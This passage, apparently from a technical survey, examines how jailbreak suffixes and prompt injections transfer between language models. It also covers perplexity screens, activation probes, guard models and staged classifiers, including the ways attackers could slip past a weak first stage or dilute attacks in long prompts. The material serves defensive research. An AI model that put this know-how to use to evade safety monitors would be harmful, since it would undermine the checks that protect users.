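Refusal connectivity is how strongly the request alone triggers refusal, and push is how far the suffix moves the model away from refusing. The orthogonal shift is the size of whatever else the suffix changes:

$$\text{orthogonal shift}=\left\|(a'-a)-\frac{(a'-a)\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v\right\|$$

They also measured how similar in meaning the new request was to the one the suffix was built for.

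They estimated the strength of each relation with logistic regression, which models the odds of success. An increase of one standard deviation in a property with coefficient β multiplies the odds by e^β. The table gives the coefficients with the first three properties considered together.

| Property | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | From Llama 3.2 to Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
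| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% | 35% |

Push was the strongest predictor of success on every model except Vicuna, where the request mattered more than the suffix. Raising push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen, but only by about 3 on Llama 3.2.

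The orthogonal shift is a less reliable predictor. Its coefficient was positive on all four models when it was considered alone, but became negative on two of them when push was included. Suffixes that push hard probably also change other things, so the shift adds little information. Similarity of meaning explained less than 5% of the variation on every model.

Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, the harder of the two models to attack, worked better on Qwen than suffixes built on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. The coefficients for transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen show a pattern similar to those for Qwen's own suffixes. Transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2 succeeded so rarely that no property was significantly related to success.

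Push is less useful for forecasting than you would expect from its coefficients. Calculating it requires running the model with the suffix in place, and a model that has moved away from refusing is already close to complying. The calculation also requires the model's activations, which an operator who rents a model normally can't see.

Ball and colleagues also ran two kinds of experiment to test whether the relations are causal. In one, they reworded requests and checked whether changes in refusal connectivity correlated with changes in attack success. The correlations had the expected sign but were tiny, at −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2, so connectivity accounted for about 3% of the variation at most.

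In the other experiment, they altered the suffix search on Llama 3.2 to favor one property or the other. Favoring push raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, and favoring the orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%. Stronger settings made the suffixes less successful than those from the unaltered search. The gains are some evidence of a causal effect, but picking the best of six settings exaggerates them. They also come from 20 requests on one model, so they don't show that either property makes a suffix more likely to work on another model.

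### Similar models and shared weaknesses

Angell and colleagues studied transfer between models more directly, with 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Most of their 10,329 prompts were not suffix attacks, since the 33 methods behind them included role-play, persuasion and encoding. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbors of each prompt in each model's activations. If G₁ and G₂ are the resulting sets of neighboring pairs, the similarity of the models is

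$$\frac{|G_1\cap G_2|}{|G_1\cup G_2|}$$

It is 1 if the models agree on every neighbor and 0 if they agree on none.

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues checked how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted success on the other. The prediction was good for every pair of highly similar models, and ranged from good to poor for dissimilar ones. They plot this relation without giving a coefficient, but it looks tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

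They then made models more similar by training one on another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The largest increase in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42, between a Qwen and a Gemma model. Attacks, including suffixes built on the newly trained models, transferred better afterward in all three pairs they tried. This is better evidence than a correlation that similarity causes transfer, although the training could have changed more than the measured similarity. It may also help explain Zou and colleagues' high rates on GPT-3.5, because Vicuna had learned from conversations with ChatGPT.

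*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared how well GCG suffixes transferred between models with how similar the models were, using 13 models in three groups. The rank correlation between similarity and transfer was +0.91 within groups but −0.34 between groups. Three other measures of similarity showed the same pattern of signs. An operator therefore has reason to worry about attacks built on close relatives of the protected model, but similarity is a poor guide to which unrelated models will produce attacks that work on it.

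Wertheizer and colleagues also trained models to process harmful prompts differently from another model. On Mistral-7B, this cut the success rate of attack suffixes built on other models from 36% to about 1%. They take this as support for the idea that shared internal structure lets attacks transfer. However, transfer also disappeared when they left out the part of the training that reduced similarity, so the experiment doesn't establish that similarity causes transfer. That part was still useful, because without it the model refused far more harmless requests.

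Models from one family usually also share a tokenizer. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) reports that suffixes transferred less well when other models' tokenizers split them differently. This is only a correlation, because the two groups of suffixes compared also came from different kinds of search. Other results suggest that a shared tokenizer is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. Zou and colleagues' suffixes worked on models with entirely different tokens, while Meade and colleagues found no reliable transfer between two Llama 2 models with the same tokenizer.

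### Rates on more recent models

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, measured transfer to seven models from 2025. Their attacks were indirect prompt injections, like those in Shi and colleagues' Gemini tests. An attack counted as successful only if an AI agent in a simulated workplace carried out the hidden instruction, such as sending an e-mail. They built GCG strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and kept only the cases in which an attack had worked on it at least once.

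| Model under attack | Strings built for one task | Strings built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Hofer and colleagues conclude that these strings are largely specific to a model family. Family may not be the only reason for the large drop outside Qwen, however. Even attacks that another program developed with direct access to GPT-5 succeeded less than 5% of the time, so GPT-5 is hard to attack from any source. The rates within the family may also overstate the strings' effect, because each attack included the hidden instruction in plain words and the rates do not subtract cases where that instruction would have worked alone. On Qwen3-4B, the plain instruction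 alone worked about a quarter of the time in one of the four simulated settings.

An attack built on one model may not work on another, even if both come from the same developer. In the Gemma study, which did not use suffix attacks, attacks produced a harmful reply 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the generation they were developed on, but only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on other generations. Gemma 4 was the most resistant to attacks developed on other generations, which succeeded 1.4% to 2.8% of the time.

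These differences in transfer rate change how useful a gibberish screen is. Suppose a service receives a million ordinary prompts and 1,000 suffix attacks a month, and its screen catches 99% of the attacks but wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary prompts, or 1,000 false alarms. If 30% of the attacks work on the protected model, the screen prevents about 297 harmful answers, with between three and four false alarms for each. If only 1% work, it prevents about 10, with about 100 false alarms for each. An operator who runs a large Qwen3 model therefore has more reason to screen for suffixes built on Qwen3-4B than one who uses GPT-5.

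Transfer might also help the defender. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether jailbreaks that work on a large model also work on small ones, so that a small model's reply could serve as a warning. It includes a prompt that drew unsafe replies from both a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and OPT-125M, but one example doesn't establish how often this happens. Ball and colleagues found that attacks carried over better from a well-defended model to a less defended one than the other way around, which is mildly encouraging for this approach. But a small model with little safety training might comply with almost anything, in which case its compliance would reveal nothing about the prompt.

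### Whether a low score transfers too

These transfer rates don't measure whether a prompt with a low surprisal score on one model will also have a low score on another. Attack transfer depends on how models have learned to refuse, while surprisal depends on how well they predict text, so one can easily carry over to a new model without the other. For example, gibberish suffixes often fail as attacks on a new model but still have high surprisal scores there.

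There is little evidence on whether an attack adapted to one scorer also gets past another. In the closest test, by Boreiko and colleagues, at least half of the attacks adapted to the word-pair table still scored far above Llama 2's own cut-off. But the test covered only one pair of scorers, in one direction, and one of the two was a table of counts. Two neural models trained on similar text could well agree more.

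A simple calculation shows how much the answer depends on that agreement. Suppose that attack scores follow a joint normal distribution under two scorers with correlation ρ, and that the average attack lies d standard deviations above each scorer's cut-off. Take an attack that only just passes scorer 1. The chance that it also passes scorer 2 is

$$\Phi\!\left(-d\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}}\right)$$

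With d = 3, the chance is about 7% if the correlation is 0.6 and about 25% if it is 0.9. At a correlation of 1, the scorers are interchangeable except for attacks exactly at the cut-off.

The relevant correlation is between the two models' scores on attacks. An operator could estimate it by scoring known attacks with both models, but the estimate might mislead because a search aimed at one model can find prompts that exploit that model's particular errors, and a collection of older attacks may contain no such prompts.

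## A cheap screen first and an expensive one second

A surprisal screen can pass the prompts it flags to a slower, more accurate check instead of blocking them, and let the rest through. The second check is often a guard model, a language model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Since 2025, several developers have also published work on activation probes, which are small trained classifiers that read the protected model's activations while that model processes a prompt.

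| Screen | Extra computation | Delay | Access needed | Work after the protected model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small separate scorer | One pass through a small model | Short | Text of the prompt | Test against attacks that work on the new model |
| Protected model scores its own prompts | Very little, unless the server has to reprocess stored text | Very short | Probabilities for the prompt's tokens | Reset the cut-off |
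| Activation probe | Very little | Short | Activations, and serving software that can extract them | Test the probe, then reset its cut-off or retrain it |
| Separate guard model | One pass through the guard, from under 1% to a quarter or more of the protected model's cost | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Text | Test against attacks that work on the new model |
| Two stages | The first stage on every prompt, the second on a few | Long only for escalated prompts | Whatever each stage needs | The work for both stages |

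An operator can hide most of the delay that a separate scorer or guard adds by running it alongside the protected model and holding back the reply until the screen finishes. But the protected model then processes even the prompts that the screen blocks.

### What two stages cost and catch

Let c₁ and c₂ be the cost of running the first and second stage on one prompt, and let f be the share of prompts that the first stage escalates. The average cost per prompt is

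$$C=c_1+f\,c_2$$

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic use this formula in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). They measure f only on harmless prompts because they assume that attacks are a negligible share of traffic.

The system catches an attack only if both stages flag it. If the first stage escalates a share d₁ of attacks, and the second catches a share d₂ of those it receives, the share caught is

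$$D=d_1\,d_2\le d_1$$

The false-alarm rates of the two stages also multiply, so the first stage can have a loose cut-off. If it escalates 5% of ordinary prompts and the second stage flags 1% of those, the combined false-alarm rate is only 0.05%.

As an invented example, suppose the first stage costs 1% as much per prompt as the second and escalates 5% of traffic. Running both stages then costs 1% plus 5%, or 6%, of what it would cost to send everything to the second stage. Suppose also that the first stage escalates 90% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those. Out of 1,000 attacks, 900 reach the second stage and it catches 855, or 85.5% of the total. Even a perfect second stage would catch only 900, because it never receives the other 100.

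To get past that limit, the operator has to improve the first stage or lower its cut-off. If a lower cut-off escalated 98% of attacks and 20% of traffic, the system would catch 93.1% of attacks at 21% of the full cost.

The 95% in this example applies only to attacks that reach the second stage, whereas published detection rates usually describe a classifier working alone. If the second stage catches 95% of all attacks when it works alone, the two stages together catch between 85% and 90%. They catch 90% if the first stage also misses every attack that the second would miss, and 85% if no attack would be missed by both.

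Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that if an attacker can get a weak first stage to classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the prompt will never reach the stronger model.

### Fewer calls to Llama Guard

Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their change-point detector, which looks for a lasting rise in the protected model's uncertainty, to select which prompts to send to Llama Guard, Meta's guard model. They tested this on 17,297 prompts, including 724 attacks with machine-made suffixes. On a data-center processor, the first version of Llama Guard took 0.55 seconds per prompt and the second version took 0.51 seconds.

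| Screen | Precision | Recall | F1 | Guard calls avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 alone | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | none |
| after the change-point detector | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
| after 5-token windowed perplexity | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 alone | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | none |
| after the change-point detector | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 33.8% |
| after 10-token windowed perplexity | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 13.5% |

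Each staged row uses the threshold that needs the fewest guard calls among those tied for the best F1 after rounding to two decimals. For Llama Guard 1, that threshold let the change-point detector avoid 7,301 calls, saving about 67 minutes of guard time out of 2 hours and 39 minutes. At the threshold with the best unrounded F1, the detector avoided only 22.3% of calls to Llama Guard 1 and 16.7% of calls to Llama Guard 2.

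F1 can fail to reflect this saving because it ignores true negatives, the ordinary prompts that a screen correctly lets through. Suppose the first stage keeps 7,000 ordinary prompts from reaching the guard, which would have passed them anyway. They remain true negatives, so F1 stays the same even though the guard does about 40% less work. F1 changes only when the first stage holds back an attack that the guard would have caught or an ordinary prompt that it would have flagged. An operator who picks the threshold with the highest F1 may therefore lose half the saving for an improvement in the third decimal place of F1.

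Rounded F1 also obscures a small loss of detection. With Llama Guard 1, recall fell from 0.85 to 0.82, or about 20 more missed attacks, while false alarms fell by roughly 45. That change raises F1 slightly but would lower F2, which counts a missed attack as heavily as four false alarms, from 0.83 to 0.82.

The savings could be quite different on real traffic. Alshaalan and Rodrigues deliberately chose ordinary prompts with about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks. This put perplexity at a disadvantage as a first stage, and whole-prompt perplexity avoided only 8 calls to Llama Guard 1 and 27 to Llama Guard 2. They set the share of attacks at 4.2% to resemble the share of toxic and unsafe messages in real logs, but optimized suffixes are probably much rarer than toxic messages. They also don't describe a separate set of prompts for choosing the thresholds, so the reported savings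 may be somewhat too high.

The test also left out plainly worded harmful requests. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that such requests have about the same entropy as the system prompt, so the change-point detector would rarely escalate them. Llama Guard might catch them if it ran alone. An operator who puts a surprisal or entropy screen in front of a guard therefore has to rely on the protected model to refuse these requests.

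### Staged classifiers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced guard models trained on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden content. These models raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and, Anthropic later reported, increased computation by 23%.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then looked for ways to detect prompts about biological weapons with less compute. They compared four separate guards, which used between 0.6% and 25% as much compute as the protected model, with classifiers that reuse the protected model's computation. A probe that averaged its scores over recent tokens did about as well as the 2% guard. A copy of the protected model with only its last layer retrained as a classifier did about as well as the 25% guard. They estimated that the probe needs roughly 0.1% extra compute and the retrained copy roughly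 4%, but these figures are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's design secret.

Using either option as a first stage in front of a full-size classifier cut computation more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. Some two-stage systems even slightly outperformed the full-size classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this happened because the stages made different errors, so the first removed more of the second's false alarms than of its correct detections. The same effect may explain why Llama Guard 1 had a slightly higher F1 behind the change-point detector. However, none of the attacks had been adapted to these classifiers.

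Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed this work into a system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and tried it on real traffic. They hired people to attack each version and counted a jailbreak as serious if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computation, relative to the first row | Production traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts |
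|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% | 1.87 |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt | 150% | 0.038% | 0.89 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.88 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.51 |

In the third system, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 of the larger classifier's compute. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, the share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report, so reducing the second stage's compute would have saved little. Replacing the small classifier with a probe cut the first stage's compute to almost nothing, and the probe escalated only 5.5% of traffic. That brings the total down to about 0.055, nearly eight times less than 0.43, in line with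 the roughly eightfold reduction they measured. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation of the final system at about 1%.

The evidence on detection is weaker because the attackers found only one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. The true rate could be from about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000, a range that includes the rates of all three other systems. The test shows that the large saving did not cause an obvious loss of protection, but the result is too imprecise to rank the systems.

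When the probe escalates a conversation, the final system combines the probe's score with the classifier's. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than the errors of two separate classifiers, so combining the probe with a classifier reduced the number of successful attacks. The first stage still limits the system, because only the probe judges the conversations it doesn't escalate.

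Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe OpenAI's staged system, in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then looks for harm. An attacker has to hide the subject of the conversation to get past the first stage, which may be harder than making the text look fluent. How much compute the system needs depends on how many users ask innocent questions about the topic.

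Google DeepMind uses probes in its public Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a first stage with two cut-offs. Prompts below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and a prompted language model judges the rest. If the first stage catches a share a of attacks outright and sends a share m to the second stage, then

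$$D=a+m\,d_2\le a+m$$

so the lower cut-off sets the limit on detection. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars overlap. Kramár and colleagues also report beating Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts cost the same, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much, so the two figures probably come from different settings.

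Probes can have the same dilution problem as whole-prompt perplexity. A simple probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks that Kramár and colleagues placed in very long prompts. Their chosen probe, which takes the highest score over ten-token windows, missed 3%. But it missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as natural-sounding stories, while Flash missed 21%.

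### Do probes benefit from matching?

A probe uses the protected model's activations mainly because they are already available. Its success doesn't prove that the protected model is the best one to use. In Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' test, the probe used activations from a model many times larger than the separate guards it was compared with, so size alone could explain the result. They did not try a probe on an equally large, unrelated model. Probes and guards are also trained on examples of harmful content, whereas a surprisal scorer only measures how predictable the text is, so these results don't show whether a matched surprisal scorer would do better.

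*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest advantages for a probe. The probe reads the activations of Beam, a Reflection AI model, while Beam carries out long tasks with software tools. With both cut-offs set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3 reading the text. But the probe had trained on about a million labeled passages of this kind, while Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model following instructions. On single requests, Kimi K3 and two other text classifiers separated harmful from harmless better than the probe at false-alarm rates below 10%. A fairer comparison would train a text classifier on the same passages as the probe.

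*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment, which tested monitors for detecting whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an injected instruction. One monitor used the activations from the original conversation. Others used activations from the same model as it reprocessed the conversation with paraphrased text, a different format or an added system prompt. On four models, the monitor with the original activations always did best, but it beat the best alternative by at most 0.014 in AUROC. On Qwen3-14B, for example, it scored 0.96, against 0.95 for the reformatted conversation and 0.88 for the paraphrase.

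The experiment always used the original model for the second reading, so it doesn't show how well a different model would do. It suggests that a second reading can recover most of what the original computation contains. The advantage of using the original computation may be even smaller for screening, because a prompt's harmfulness depends less on the particular model than a change in that model's answer does.

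### Probes after an update

Reading activations requires control over the software that serves the model. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a system that installs hooks in this software to copy activations as the model runs. By default, the system keeps monitoring separate from text generation, so if a probe is slow, it loses data instead of delaying the reply.

Alfano and colleagues held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 users sharing four processors, this reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss to 0.6% but required a quarter more hardware.

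An update to the protected model can change its activations enough to make a probe unreliable. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that storing a model's weights at lower precision left probes largely intact, but fine-tuning often made them less accurate. In many cases, the activations still contained the relevant information, but in a form the old probe no longer read correctly. Realigning the activations sometimes repaired the probe without labeled examples.

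Tests that moved probes between a base model and its chat version gave conflicting results. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes trained on the base models of four families ranked prompts about as well on the chat versions. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) moved probes from chat to base models, and AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.72 for Mistral and from 1.00 to 0.70 for Llama. The second study's probes read the models' responses, where chat training may matter more than it does for recognizing a harmful request.

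As with surprisal, a probe can keep its ranking of prompts and still need a new cut-off. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) kept cut-offs fixed while the model changed. When Qwen2.5-7B became a chat model, the false-alarm rate changed by less than a factor of two, which could still mean a rise from 1% to nearly 2%. The study also estimates the new rate from the mean and spread of ordinary prompts' scores, so an operator could check the cut-off with stored ordinary prompts, as with a surprisal screen.

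Larger changes call for a new probe. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 steps of continued training. *PGuard* (2026) attaches a guard to the protected model and trains a separate guard for each model, using the same recipe.

### Small and large guard models

A separate guard reads only text, so an operator can change its size without changing its access to the protected model. Meta offers its Prompt Guard 2 classifier with either 86 million or 22 million parameters. Meta's *Prompt Guard* recommends the smaller one to developers who have limited resources and need only English, despite its "slightly lower attack-prevention rate". The two differ in more than size because, according to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the larger guard was built from a multilingual model and the smaller one from a different model. Both use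 a modified tokenizer to resist attacks that break words into fragments or insert spaces.

Within a model family, larger guards usually perform modestly better. *Exstill* (2026) reports an F1 for French prompts of 86.4 for a guard with 1.7 billion parameters and 87.9 for the 4-billion-parameter version. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored 85.2 with 0.6 billion parameters and 87.7 with 4 billion. On a current data-center processor, a 1.7-billion-parameter model took 26.8 milliseconds to return a verdict and a 4-billion-parameter model took 39.0. The half-second that Llama Guard needed in the staging experiment is therefore no longer typical, and avoiding a call now saves less time.

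Differences between model families can matter more than size. In the same French test, Llama Guard 4 scored only 56.6 with 12 billion parameters. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that its 0.6-billion-parameter guard beat the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on average when classifying prompts. *GLiGuard* (2026) came within 1.7 points of the best F1, achieved by a 7-billion-parameter guard, and had up to 16.6 times lower latency than the larger guards in its speed test. The largest guard in that comparison, the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, did worse than several much smaller ones. Training data and methods probably explain much of this. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) therefore trains its small and large classifiers on the same data for its main comparison.

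Kramár and colleagues' test of prompted models also shows that a single score can mislead. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly higher weighted error than the smaller Flash. It raised fewer false alarms on harmless security questions (6.7% against 14.1%) but missed more short attacks (16.0% against 8.6%). A model that rarely raises false alarms may suit a second stage, but a first stage has to catch as many attacks as possible.

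An operator can also use a small guard as the first stage. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) recommends its 0.8-billion-parameter guard for checking every request and its 4-billion-parameter version for rechecking borderline cases. If compute is proportional to model size and the small guard escalates 10% of traffic, the two stages use about 30% as much compute as sending everything to the large guard. With the smallest GPT-2 as the first stage and the same escalation rate, the figure would be about 13%. The small guard uses more compute than GPT-2, but it can escalate a harmful request written in ordinary prose, which GPT-2 would usually let through.
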